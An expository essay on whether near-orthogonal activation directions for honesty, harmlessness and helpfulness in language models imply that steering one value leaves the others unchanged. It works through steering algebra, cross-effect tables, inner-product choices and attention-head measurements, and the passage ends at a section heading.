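# Whether geometric independence of value representations implies behavioral independence of values

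## The question, and the terms it needs

Large language models process text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Interpretability research has repeatedly found that a concept can correspond to a direction in the space of activations, so that shifting the activations in that direction makes the model more cheerful, for example, or more likely to refuse. Researchers have looked for such directions for the values that developers want a model to show, such as honesty, and some pairs of these directions are almost at right angles. Two directions are *geometrically independent* if they are at right angles, because moving along one does not change the position along the other. Two values are *behaviorally independent* if changing how strongly a model shows one does not change how strongly it shows the other. Whether geometric independence implies behavioral independence matters to anyone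 who wants to change one trait of a model without changing the rest.

Suppose an engineer wants a chatbot to be more honest. The engineer finds a direction for honesty and another for harmlessness, measures an angle of 89 degrees between them, and concludes that strengthening honesty will not affect harmlessness. The engineer therefore skips the harmlessness tests.

Published papers use similar reasoning. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, write that the vectors for unrelated concepts are probably close to orthogonal (at right angles), "so steering in one should have little effect on the other". Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, studied attention heads, the components that move information between words. In four open models, they found mean angles of 87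 to 94 degrees between honesty and harmlessness, and inferred that interventions should be most specific for that pair. Yet when they suppressed the heads most associated with harmlessness, helpfulness or honesty, the other two values changed as well. They attributed this to shared heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, 95 of the roughly 154 heads that rank highest for honesty also rank highest for harmlessness. Suppressing a head removes everything it carries, not just one direction, so the result does not refute the engineer, but the angle did not predict what this intervention would do.

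### Helpful, honest and harmless

Most of these experiments take their values from a short list in a 2021 paper by Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* defines an aligned AI as one that is "helpful, honest, and harmless". A helpful system makes a clear attempt at the task and asks for details it lacks. An honest one gives accurate information with the right degree of confidence and does not misrepresent its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory output and politely refuses to assist with dangerous acts. Askell and colleagues said they chose the three words because they are simple and memorable. They expected the three values to conflict, and thought the best behavior would be a compromise between them.

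The definitions overlap, because Askell and colleagues define helpfulness as attempting the task as long as doing so isn't harmful. Later training data also mixed the values. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), crowdworkers compared pairs of responses. Those on the helpfulness task picked the response that was more helpful *and honest*, while a separate group tried to provoke harmful output. Models trained only on the helpfulness data were far easier to lead into harmful answers than models trained on both kinds. In 2026, a researcher who looks for three separate directions in a model is therefore using labels that come from overlapping categories.

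### Directions, and how researchers find them

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token (a word or a piece of one), it keeps a vector that starts as an encoding of the token. Each layer takes the vector as input, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the vector is the sum of the original encoding and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream. Information stays in it unless a later layer deletes it. In the four models in *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which have seven or eight billion parameters, the residual stream has 3,584 or 4,096 entries.

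No single entry is special. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for directions, each of which may combine thousands of entries. Rotation also preserves every angle, which is partly why angles seem natural to measure.

A standard recipe for finding a direction is the difference in means. The researcher collects one set of texts that show the value (truthful answers, for example) and another that lack it (false answers to the same questions), runs the model on both, and records the activations at a chosen layer. If ā is the average activation over the first set and b̄ the average over the second, the direction is

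v = (ā − b̄) / ‖ā − b̄‖

where the division gives v a length of one. The number vᵀh, the inner product of v with an activation h, is then the coordinate of h along v, a measure of how strongly the value is present in that activation.

The other common tool is the probe. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) gave this name to simple linear classifiers that predict a label from a layer's activations while the network stays fixed. For a yes-or-no label, the probe computes a weighted sum θᵀh, with learned weights θ, and converts it to a probability. These weights also define a direction. Ma and colleagues fitted a probe in every attention head to find the heads where, for instance, truthful and false answers were easiest to tell apart, then took differences in means to get directions for those heads.

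To compare two directions u and w, researchers compute the cosine similarity:

cos(u, w) = uᵀw / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 when they are the same, −1 when they are opposite and 0 when they are orthogonal. A cosine of 0.1 means an angle of about 84 degrees, which most authors would call nearly orthogonal.

All of this depends on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates three claims that go by this name: pairs of inputs that differ only in the concept all differ within a shared subspace, a linear probe can measure the concept, and adding a vector can change it. Earlier theoretical work showed that the three coincide under a suitable inner product, but Lee and colleagues stress that the proof covers only the last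 layer. Steering usually happens in the middle layers, where adding the direction that measures a value may not change that value.

### Steering, ablation and the algebra behind the inference

*Steering* adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α strengthens the value and a negative α weakens it. *Directional ablation* removes whatever component the activation has along the direction:

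h′ = h − vvᵀh

Now let v be the honesty direction and r the harmlessness direction, both of length one. The harmlessness coordinate after each operation is

steering: rᵀh′ = rᵀh + α(rᵀv)

ablation: rᵀh′ = rᵀh − (rᵀv)(vᵀh)

If rᵀv = 0, the last term vanishes in both lines and the harmlessness coordinate does not change. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) give the ablation case as the intuition behind treating orthogonality as a sign of causal independence.

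For example, if h = (3, 2, 5), v = (1, 0, 0) and r = (0, 1, 0), ablating v turns h into (0, 2, 5) and leaves the coordinate along r (the harmlessness coordinate) at 2. If r were instead (0.6, 0.8, 0), which has a cosine of 0.6 with v, the same ablation would cut that coordinate from 3.4 to 1.6. If v and r were nearly orthogonal, with a cosine of 0.05, pushing h 10 units along v would move the coordinate by half a unit.

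The identity holds exactly for every activation and steering strength, which makes the engineer's conclusion attractive, but the identity covers only one vector at one layer. Many more layers process that vector before the model produces the text a user reads.

### A table of cross-effects

Behavioral independence needs a definition that refers to behavior. Let B_j be a score for how far the model's output shows behavior j. The cross-effect of i on j is the change in that score when someone steers i:

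T(i→j) = B_j(with i steered) − B_j(without steering)

Raj calls this quantity transfer. In Raj's experiments, B_j is the average probability the model gives to the answer matching behavior j when choosing between two answers. Computing T for every ordered pair of behaviors fills a table with one row for each steered behavior and one column for each measured behavior. The diagonal entries are the intended effects, and *behavioral independence* means that every other entry is zero.

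In one small example, Ogasawara and colleagues steered a model away from sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and, separately, toward warmth. Without steering, the model scored 85.0 per cent on sycophancy and 61.5 per cent on warmth. Steering changed these scores as follows, in percentage points.

| Intervention | Change in sycophancy | Change in warmth |
|---|---|---|
| Steering against sycophancy | −39.0 | −35.0 |
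| Steering toward warmth | −0.5 | +4.5 |

Making the model less sycophantic reduced its warmth nearly as much as its sycophancy, while making it warmer barely changed its sycophancy. The relation is asymmetric, so a test that steers in only one direction can miss an effect in the other. The −0.5 change in sycophancy is also hard to interpret, because steering toward warmth barely changed warmth itself and sycophancy was already high, with little room to rise. A small off-diagonal effect is informative only if steering has a large effect on the trait it targets.

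Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, applied this safeguard to a much larger table. They scored 67 behaviors in three models and gave a behavior a row only if steering it reliably changed that behavior. Between 47 and 52 of the 67 qualified, depending on the model. To calculate each entry, they steered at five strengths, had another language model grade the outputs from 1 to 4, and took the slope of a line fitted through the grades.

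Under this definition, the rows should use comparable doses, because a larger dose has larger effects on everything. Raj scales the dose to the activations, and for the transfer measurements the added vector is a fifth as long as a typical residual-stream vector at that layer. No experiment can establish an effect of exactly zero. The smallest effect that Ong and colleagues could detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points on their scale, so an empty cell in their table means an effect below that size. An effect can also be real but small. *PERSONA* (2026), which concerns personality traits, found that a vector for compassion raised agreeableness by 5.3 points per unit of steering and extraversion by 0.6, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 0.8. The interval excludes zero, so the two traits are not strictly independent, but a ratio of about nine to one is close enough to independence for most purposes.

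The entries off the diagonal are *spillover*: changes in a value that nobody targeted. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, take the term from causal inference, where a treatment given to one group can affect people outside it. (They report it on a different scale, as the share of comparisons in which a judge finds more of an untargeted value in the steered response than in the original, so that 50 per cent means no spillover.)

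Spillover is different from a *trade-off*, in which no available response scores best on both values. A request for help planning a bank robbery creates a trade-off between helpfulness to the user and harmlessness to others for any model, whatever its activations look like. The loss of warmth in the table above need not have come from a trade-off. In one prompt that Ogasawara and colleagues describe, a user feels low and wants to eat ice cream, and a reply can be kind and still mention moderation. If steering against sycophancy removes the kindness there, the cause is the intervention or the model.

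Neither notion is the same as statistical independence in the data. Across a large sample of ordinary responses, two behaviors may rise and fall together because the same prompts call for both. Medical questions, for example, might prompt both caution and long answers, but that wouldn't mean that steering toward caution lengthens answers. Behaviors can also be more closely linked under steering than unsteered text would suggest. In the table from Ong and colleagues, a single pattern, roughly elaborate against terse, accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in cross-effects. When they graded the same behaviors in unsteered text, the leading pattern accounted for only 9 to 10 per cent.

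### The inference in five premises

The route from orthogonal directions to a table with zeros off the diagonal passes through several claims, and the engineer has checked at most one of them. With v for honesty and r for harmlessness, they are:

1. *Measurement*: v and r are the directions that the model itself uses to produce honest and harmless behavior.
2. *Geometry*: v and r are orthogonal, in a sense of "orthogonal" that matters to the model's computation.
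3. *Isolation*: a change along v leaves the coordinate along r unchanged in all later layers.
4. *Readout*: how harmless the output is depends only on the harmlessness coordinate, and how honest it is depends only on the honesty coordinate.
5. *Compatibility*: at least one available response satisfies both values.

If all five hold, the conclusion follows. Measurement means that steering along v changes the model's honesty and that r tracks its harmlessness. Geometry and the algebra above imply that the harmlessness coordinate is the same just after the intervention as just before. Isolation preserves that equality through the remaining layers. Readout then implies that an unchanged coordinate gives unchanged harmlessness, so T(honesty→harmlessness) = 0. The same steps with v and r exchanged show that the other entry is also 0. Readout depends on compatibility. If a request admits no response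 that is both fully honest and fully harmless, the two coordinates cannot each determine their own behavior, because some combinations of scores are impossible. Compatibility is listed separately because its failure comes from the request, so redesigning the directions would not repair it.

A probe with high accuracy establishes that information about a value is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge care about what can be concluded from presence alone. How independent the values appear can also depend on the method used to find their directions. Pan and colleagues studied four values in debates about climate policy, using two methods on the same model. They trained probes, and they also took differences in means between prompts that asked for a persona stressing the value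 and neutral prompts. The probe directions were nearly orthogonal to one another, with cosines below 0.20, which would suggest that the values are nearly independent. The difference-in-means directions had cosines of 0.70 to 0.85, which would suggest that they are entangled. Cosines between the two sets of directions were only 0.01 to 0.09.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the directions that detect a value are not the ones that steer it. Their steering test, on a smaller model, supports this less clearly. Probe directions raised the intended value in 55.5 per cent of comparisons, and uncorrected difference-in-means directions did so in 55.2 per cent. The directions still depend on the method used to find them, so the angle between honesty and harmlessness is defined only once that method is specified.

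The geometry premise has a similar gap. The angle between two directions depends on the choice of inner product, and the usual one is a convention. Lee and colleagues also note that even random concepts can be nearly orthogonal in spaces with thousands of dimensions, so we may learn little from finding a right angle. And if a model represents more features than it has dimensions, as work on *superposition* proposes, its feature directions cannot all be orthogonal.

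The one-line algebra does not establish isolation. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear*, a technical note on the transformer, explains that a vector added at one layer stays in the sum, but every later layer receives a different input and, because the layers are nonlinear, adds something different. The architecture does not guarantee that these changes have no component along r. Under a test from Wollschläger and colleagues, two directions have *representational independence* if ablating either one leaves the cosine between the activations and the other direction unchanged at every layer examined. During text generation, each token the model produces also becomes part of its next input, so an intervention that changes an early word changes the context for everything after it.

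Readout can fail even where the other premises hold. For a small change Δh in the activations, the harmlessness score changes by approximately gᵀΔh, where g is the *readout gradient*, the direction in which that score rises fastest. Steering honesty sets Δh = αv, so the cross-effect is approximately α(gᵀv), which is zero when v is orthogonal to g. The engineer, however, measured the angle between v and r. The two angles agree if g points along r, which is the readout premise, at least for small changes. Ma and colleagues prove that combined interventions on several values can improve all of them together, assuming weak coupling between one value's gradient and another's intervention. They support this assumption partly with measured angles between difference-in-means directions, which is the same inference the engineer made.

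The five premises are sufficient for independence but not necessary. A table can have near-zero entries off the diagonal for other reasons, such as a behavior that hardly responds to anything, so if a premise fails, independence is no longer guaranteed, but spillover may not occur. Experiments have found both spillover and near-independence. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. No pair had a cosine above 0.086, yet steering one trait still affected others. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) found that a direction for flattering praise had cosines below 0.2 with directions for two kinds of agreement, a looser standard of orthogonality. They did not take this as proof that a model uses the directions independently,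 so they steered each behavior and measured all three. The steered behavior changed strongly, and the other two hardly changed.

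## What an angle between two directions measures

In a space with thousands of dimensions, nearly all pairs of directions are close to 90 degrees apart. The 89-degree angle the engineer found is therefore not a good reason to conclude that honesty and harmlessness are separate.

### Right angles by default

If we rotate the space so that one unit vector points along the first axis, its cosine with a second unit vector v is v₁, the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries add up to 1, so if v points in a random direction, each square averages 1/d by symmetry. Since v and −v are equally likely, the cosine averages zero, and its standard deviation is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this as 0.051 for 384 dimensions. For the 4,096 dimensions of a typical eight-billion-parameter model, it is 1/64, or 0.016, which corresponds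 to an angle about 0.9 degrees away from a right angle. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) describes the same fact geometrically. If one vector is the north pole, most of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator.

About 95 per cent of random pairs in 4,096 dimensions are between 88.2 and 91.8 degrees apart, and roughly a quarter are further from a right angle than the engineer's pair. Angles vary more in smaller spaces. An attention head in Llama 3.1 8B has 128 dimensions, which gives a standard deviation of about 5 degrees. Around half of all random pairs there fall between 87 and 94 degrees, the range of mean angles that Ma and colleagues found between honesty and harmlessness.

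Directions from a trained model are not random draws, and some pairs are far from orthogonal. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built 1,036 concept vectors from sets of stories. In Qwen3-8B, the vector for warmth had a cosine of 0.943 with the one for empathy and 0.850 with the one for care. A cosine of 0.85 is more than 50 standard deviations from what chance would produce, so it is strong evidence that the model represents the two concepts in related ways. (Even these neighbors were distinguishable. Vectors built from separate halves of the stories showed that the gap between each concept and its nearest neighbor was at least 2.4 times the estimated noise.)

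A right angle between honesty and harmlessness does rule out an overlap of that size, but a right angle between honesty and almost anything else would also rule it out. Directions for unrelated concepts, found by the same method in the same layer, are a better baseline than the formula because activations are not spread evenly over all directions. *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) compared activations for different entities and found that the ordinary angles between them were systematically shifted, while a corrected inner product centered the angles near 90 degrees.

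### The same outputs at 45 degrees

The angle can also change while the model's behavior stays the same. Suppose a toy model's activation has two entries, an honesty score and a harmlessness score, so the steering directions are u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), at right angles. A change of coordinates that replaces every vector (a, b) with (a + b, b) leaves the honesty direction at (1, 0) but moves the harmlessness direction to (1, 1), so the angle between them becomes 45 degrees. The new model behaves the same because it computes honesty as the first entry minus the second, which gives the original score.

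| | Original coordinates | New coordinates | Honesty, harmlessness in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before steering | (3, 2) | (5, 2) | 3, 2 |
| After adding 4 times the honesty direction | (7, 2) | (9, 2) | 7, 2 |
| After adding 4 times the harmlessness direction | (3, 6) | (9, 6) | 3, 6 |

The two models agree for every activation and every dose. In the second, the values are independent under steering although their directions are 45 degrees apart. Making the directions perpendicular by steering harmlessness along (0, 1) instead would create spillover. Each unit added would raise harmlessness by 1 and lower honesty by 1. The models can differ under ablation, because the inner product determines how much ablation removes. Ablating the honesty direction from the unsteered activation gives an honesty score of 0 in the first model and −2 in the second.

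The product gᵀv of a steering vector v and the weights g used to compute a score is the same in both models. If an invertible matrix A transforms the steering vector, its inverse transpose A⁻ᵀ transforms the weights, and the two cancel. The product uᵀw of two steering vectors can change, because A transforms both vectors and the product becomes uᵀAᵀAw.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, showed that the last step of a language model has the same freedom. That step uses a vector λ for the context and an *unembedding vector* γ(y) for each possible next token y, and gives y a probability proportional to exp(λᵀγ(y)). For any invertible matrix A, replacing every γ(y) with Aγ(y) and every λ with A⁻ᵀλ leaves the probabilities unchanged. The training objective depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so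 it does not favor one set of angles over another.

### What normalization rules out

Real transformers, unlike the toy model, have a normalization step that rescales the vector before each block of computation. The common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size. A rotation preserves the vector's length, so later weights can still undo it after this step. The coordinate change in the toy model stretches some activations more than others, so in general no fixed set of weights can undo it after normalization. The proofs in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) show the same limit, allowing any invertible matrix without normalization but only orthogonal ones (rotations and reflections) with it.

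Rotations do work in practice. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates models so that they can run with four-bit numbers, relying on a theorem that rotating the weights and activations leaves the output unchanged. RMSNorm also has learned scales, one per entry, but *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the next weight matrix can absorb them. *KroQuant* (2026) checked numerically whether normalizing commutes with rotating, and found a largest discrepancy of 0.0000017 for RMSNorm and 0.92 for LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. LayerNorm therefore allows a narrower set of rotations, unless someone first rewrites the model in RMSNorm form.

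This is a good reply to the 45-degree example for the residual stream, but it does not cover the inside of an attention head. A head multiplies its input by a value matrix and later by an output matrix. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) proves that, whatever the normalization, any invertible matrix can be inserted between the two without changing the model's outputs if the output matrix is adjusted to undo it. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) likewise finds that all layers must share one rotation, while the invertible matrices inside each layer's heads can be chosen freely. Researchers who fit probes head by head usually record activations between the value and output matrices, so an angle of 87 degrees measured there could be 45 degrees in a model with identical outputs.

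Even in the residual stream, normalization makes the angle a definite property of a given model but does not make it relevant to behavior. With its weights fixed, the second toy model has a definite angle of 45 degrees, yet its two values are still independent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the vector that represents a feature can be almost orthogonal to the vector that reads it, and that two different features can have almost the same representation vector. Different features must lie in roughly orthogonal directions only if all these vectors have lengths near 1.

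### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch wanted an inner product under which right angles mean something. They begin with pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as "king" and "queen" for male→female. Two concepts are *causally separable* if they can vary freely, so that every combination of their values is a possible output. Male→female and English→French are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations, but English→French and English→Russian are not.

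Each concept W then has two directions. If the differences γ(queen) − γ(king), γ(woman) − γ(man) and so on all point the same way, that shared direction, γ̄_W, is the reading direction. It follows from the softmax formula that the log-odds of "queen" against "king" are proportional to λᵀγ̄_W. The steering direction, λ̄_W, is the way λ moves when a context changes in W and in nothing separable from W, as between "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". Park, Choe and Veitch prove that, for any Z separable from W,

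λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_W > 0 and λ̄_Wᵀγ̄_Z = 0.

Adding λ̄_W therefore makes "queen" more likely relative to "king" without changing the odds of "King" against "king". This is a theorem about behavioral independence, but it concerns the product of a steering direction and a reading direction, which stays the same under a change of coordinates.

Pairs of contexts that differ in exactly one concept are hard to find, so they compute steering directions from reading directions instead. This requires an inner product ⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀMb, which they call *causal* if it makes the reading directions of separable concepts orthogonal. They prove that if there are enough separable concepts to span the space, multiplying a concept W's reading direction γ̄_W by M gives its steering direction.

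To find M, they make an assumption about the vocabulary: among words drawn uniformly at random, separable concepts are uncorrelated. Learning that a random word is French, for example, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. Under this assumption M depends on Σ, the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors, but d numbers remain free. Park, Choe and Veitch say that they have no principle for choosing them, and they take the simplest option:

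M = Σ⁻¹

An equivalent procedure is to multiply every unembedding vector by Σ^(−1/2), which gives the cloud of tokens the same spread in every direction (*whitening*), and then to measure ordinary angles. The result is the same in every equivalent model. If A transforms the unembedding vectors, the covariance becomes AΣAᵀ, and

(Aa)ᵀ(AΣAᵀ)⁻¹(Ab) = aᵀΣ⁻¹b.

They tested this on Llama 2 7B with 27 concepts, mostly verb forms, other word forms and pairs of languages. Under the causal inner product, most pairs of concept directions were nearly orthogonal, with larger products within groups of related concepts. When they added the male→female direction to contexts such as "Long live the", "queen" became more likely than "king", and when they added the largest amount, "king" dropped out of the five most likely words. They were surprised that the ordinary inner product also made most separable concepts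 orthogonal in Llama 2. In Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, while the causal one still did.

None of the 27 concepts is a value like honesty, and the method needs pairs of single tokens that differ only in the concept, which are hard to imagine for honesty. Park, Choe and Veitch also start from concepts that can vary freely and choose an inner product that makes them orthogonal, which doesn't support the engineer's reverse inference from orthogonality to values that can vary freely. For honesty and harmlessness, causal separability would require a possible response for every combination of the two, including one that is both honest and harmless. The compatibility premise is that such a response exists, and some requests violate it.

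### Orthogonality without independence

Ordinary angles tracked meaning in Llama 2, which is odd if the training objective ignores them. Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, attribute this link between angle and meaning to gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights. In their simplified model of language, a context fixes some yes-or-no concepts and leaves others open, and the full set of concepts determines the next token. They prove that on one part of this prediction task, under suitable starting conditions, gradient descent turns a concept's steering direction and reading direction toward each other until they coincide. They also prove that if the model has learned the right probabilities, and two concepts have no chain of dependencies between them, the reading direction of one is orthogonal to the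 steering direction of the other. If both results hold, the two concepts' reading directions are orthogonal in the ordinary sense.

So independent concepts can lead to ordinary right angles between directions, though Jiang and colleagues warn that the conditions for this can fail in real language models. Their simulations give less support to the reverse inference, from right angles to independent concepts. Given enough dimensions, the simulated models learned nearly orthogonal directions for *dependent* concepts too. Jiang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the vectors grow long. The product of a concept's own steering and reading vectors has to be large, while products across concepts often have to stay small to match the data, so the cosines across concepts shrink toward zero. Two long vectors with a near-zero cosine can still have a product large enough to affect the output.

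A critique of the causal inner product, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, argues that whitening makes nearly everything look orthogonal. It reran the code from a follow-up paper, in which Park and others had extended the causal inner product to categories such as mammals within animals, and added three controls:

- *Emotions.* Joy and sadness are opposites, so words for joy should sit on the negative side of the sadness axis. They were spread around zero.
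- *Nonsense.* Five made-up categories of about a hundred unrelated objects each ("toaster", "penguin", "jelly") gave the same pattern as the animals.
- *No training.* So did real categories with a random, untrained unembedding matrix.

If a vocabulary had no more tokens than the space has dimensions, d, whitening could make all the token vectors exactly orthogonal, and any scheme of categories, even an arbitrary one, would show the predicted right angles. Real vocabularies are larger, so the result holds only up to errors of about 1/√d. Inner products between concepts would have to be clearly smaller than 1/√d to be evidence of learned structure.

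A reader of the critique questioned what the original plot tests, because its axes come from the same words it displays, so words from any category would land in roughly the same places. If so, the plot is weak support for the original claim. The controls do not undermine all of the earlier work, because they did not include the steering experiments, and high dimension alone does not explain why Park, Choe and Veitch found larger products within groups of related concepts. But if joy and sadness look orthogonal after whitening, a right angle between whitened directions cannot show that two concepts vary independently.

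### Measuring distance by what the output does

Another approach starts from behavior and works back, so that two activations count as close if they lead to similar outputs. Let J be the Jacobian at some layer, the table of how fast each output changes with each entry of the activation. A small step δ in the activation changes the output by about Jδ. If a matrix g measures the size of changes in the output, the squared length of the step is

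δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀgJ.

G is the *pullback metric*, and aᵀGb is the corresponding inner product. When the output is the two scores and distance between scores is measured in the ordinary way, the honesty and harmlessness directions are at exactly 90 degrees under this inner product in both toy models. This angle depends on the models' behavior rather than on the coordinates.

For a language model, the natural output is the distribution over next tokens. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) measures change in this distribution by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For a small step δ, the divergence is approximately ½δᵀGδ, where G is the covariance of the unembedding vectors with each token weighted by its current probability. G therefore differs from context to context, whereas Σ weights all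 tokens equally and stays the same.

The three inventors of the causal inner product have since moved to this weighted covariance. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) object that the earlier method controlled differences between token scores (logits), and "logit differences are not probabilities". The odds of "King" against "king" can stay fixed while both words become less likely and a third becomes more likely. They also object to adding a probe's weights directly to an activation, since those weights are for reading activations, not steering them. *FishBack* (2026) makes the same point for middle layers. Converting reading weights q into a steering vector M⁻¹q requires a metric M, and ordinary steering implicitly sets M to the identity.

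Park, Nief and colleagues call their corrected method dual steering. They study it at the last layer, where it makes many small steps and recomputes the covariance at each one. They prove that it reaches a given probe score with the least change to the output distribution. If the probe is exact and the distribution splits cleanly into the concept and everything else, the method also changes everything else as little as possible. In one test on Gemma 3 4B, they steered from plain verbs ("maintain") toward third-person forms ("maintains"). Ordinary steering raised the probability of the unrelated word "to" along the way, while dual steering moved probability from the plain verbs to their third-person forms. Across the concepts they tested, dual steering preserved untargeted content better, though ordinary steering sometimes did well when it used a difference in means as its direction.

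In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) applied the pullback idea deeper in a model, at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, averaged the activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. For weekdays the curve is a loop. They fitted a second curve through the average output distributions, taking square roots of the probabilities so that ordinary distance becomes Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are.

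They found a pullback path without computing G. They picked 20 target distributions along the behavior curve, started with a straight path through activation space, and adjusted it until the model's outputs matched the targets. They then checked how closely the adjusted path followed the activation curve, which they had fitted without using the targets.

| Task | Correlation with distance in behavior: along the activation curve | Correlation with distance in behavior: straight line | Fit to the activation curve (R²): pullback path | Fit to the activation curve (R²): straight line |
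|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.24 |

Geometry clearly matters here, since distance along the curve predicts how much the output changes. Ordinary distance predicts it less well, and sometimes badly. Steering along the curve also kept outputs about 2.8 times closer to the model's natural ones than steering in a straight line did. This comparison somewhat overstates the curve's advantage, because straight-line steering replaced the entire activation, while curve steering replaced only its component in a 64-dimensional subspace.

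The experiment closest to the engineer's problem used a five-by-five grid of arbitrary words. The model learned to predict neighboring words from a long random walk on the grid. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a curved surface to the activations and found that moving along one of its coordinates shifted the model's predictions horizontally with little vertical change, while moving along the other did the reverse. This is close to behavioral independence, but it came from coordinates on a fitted surface, not from two fixed directions at right angles. The researchers did not test refusal or sycophancy, and they say it is unclear whether such concepts have this kind of geometry.

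### Which inner product supports a claim about behavior

At the last layer, the question of which inner product to use does not arise. Adding a vector s to λ changes the log-odds of token a against token b by exactly

sᵀ(γ(a) − γ(b)).

If a behavior comes down to a choice between two tokens, steering with s at the last layer is guaranteed not to change their relative odds when s is orthogonal to the difference between the tokens' unembedding vectors, because the model uses that difference to compute the odds. The angle between two steering vectors, or between two probes, gives no such guarantee, and whitening does not provide one for values like honesty.

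In earlier layers, the pullback metric supports a narrower claim, that a small step with almost no length under G will hardly change the next-token distribution in that context. Two steps that are orthogonal under G can still affect the same behavior. Suppose that steering honesty makes "Unfortunately" a more likely first word and steering harmlessness does the same for "Sorry". The two changes in the output could be orthogonal, but a judge who scores refusals would count both. To know whether steering honesty changes harmlessness, the engineer needs the product of the honesty vector with the readout gradient for harmlessness, which depends on all the layers in between. The same caution applies to methods that correct steering vectors using their Gram matrix, since that matrix usually contains ordinary inner products.

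Each of these metrics also describes a single next-token prediction. Wurgaft and colleagues leave whole sequences to future work, but judging whether a model has been honest usually requires a whole answer.

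## Directions found for honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness

The measurement premise requires that the honesty and harmlessness directions researchers find are the ones the model uses. Researchers find these directions by comparing sets of texts, so the "honesty" direction is whatever separates one set from the other in the part of the model they chose to examine.

### Attention heads that carry values

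Ma and colleagues used a separate dataset for each value. For honesty, they used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions written to elicit answers based on common misconceptions, with true and false answers to each. For harmlessness, they used about 52,000 single-turn examples from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of human comparisons, and labeled the preferred response harmless and the rejected one harmful. For helpfulness, they used HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate responses from 0 to 4. They labeled responses rated 4 helpful and those rated 0 or 1 unhelpful.

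They fitted their probes to each head's activation at the last token of the question and answer. The 15 per cent of heads with the most accurate probes for a value became its "value heads". Many heads made the list for two values, and for those they computed the angle between the two difference-in-means directions. The mean angles were:

| Model | Harmlessness and helpfulness | Helpfulness and honesty | Harmlessness and honesty |
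|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8° | 83.5° | 93.8° |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 65.9° | 83.1° | 94.4° |
| Qwen3-8B | 71.7° | 79.8° | 87.2° |
| Qwen3-4B | 69.1° | 79.0° | 88.6° |

The paper identifies helpfulness and honesty as the most orthogonal pair in its main text, but harmlessness and honesty in its appendix. The measurements support the appendix in all four models. According to the main text, harmlessness and honesty conflict in only a small subset of shared heads, at angles of 90 to 120 degrees. But the median angle between them is above 93 degrees in both Llama models, so more than half of the shared heads exceed 90 degrees, though many only slightly.

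For harmlessness and honesty, the average angles are about what chance would produce, but the angles in individual heads vary more than chance predicts. Their standard deviation is 7 to 10 degrees, compared with 5 for random pairs of directions in 128 dimensions. The two values therefore seem to be positively related in some heads and negatively related in others, which the averages hide.

The harmlessness and helpfulness directions are 64 to 72 degrees apart (cosines of 0.44 to 0.31), which is closer than chance would explain. This partial agreement is surprising because Askell and colleagues expected the two values to conflict. Both directions may partly track general quality, since the preferred response in one dataset and the top-rated response in the other are both likely to be better written. Ma and colleagues did not test this explanation.

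### What masking the heads did

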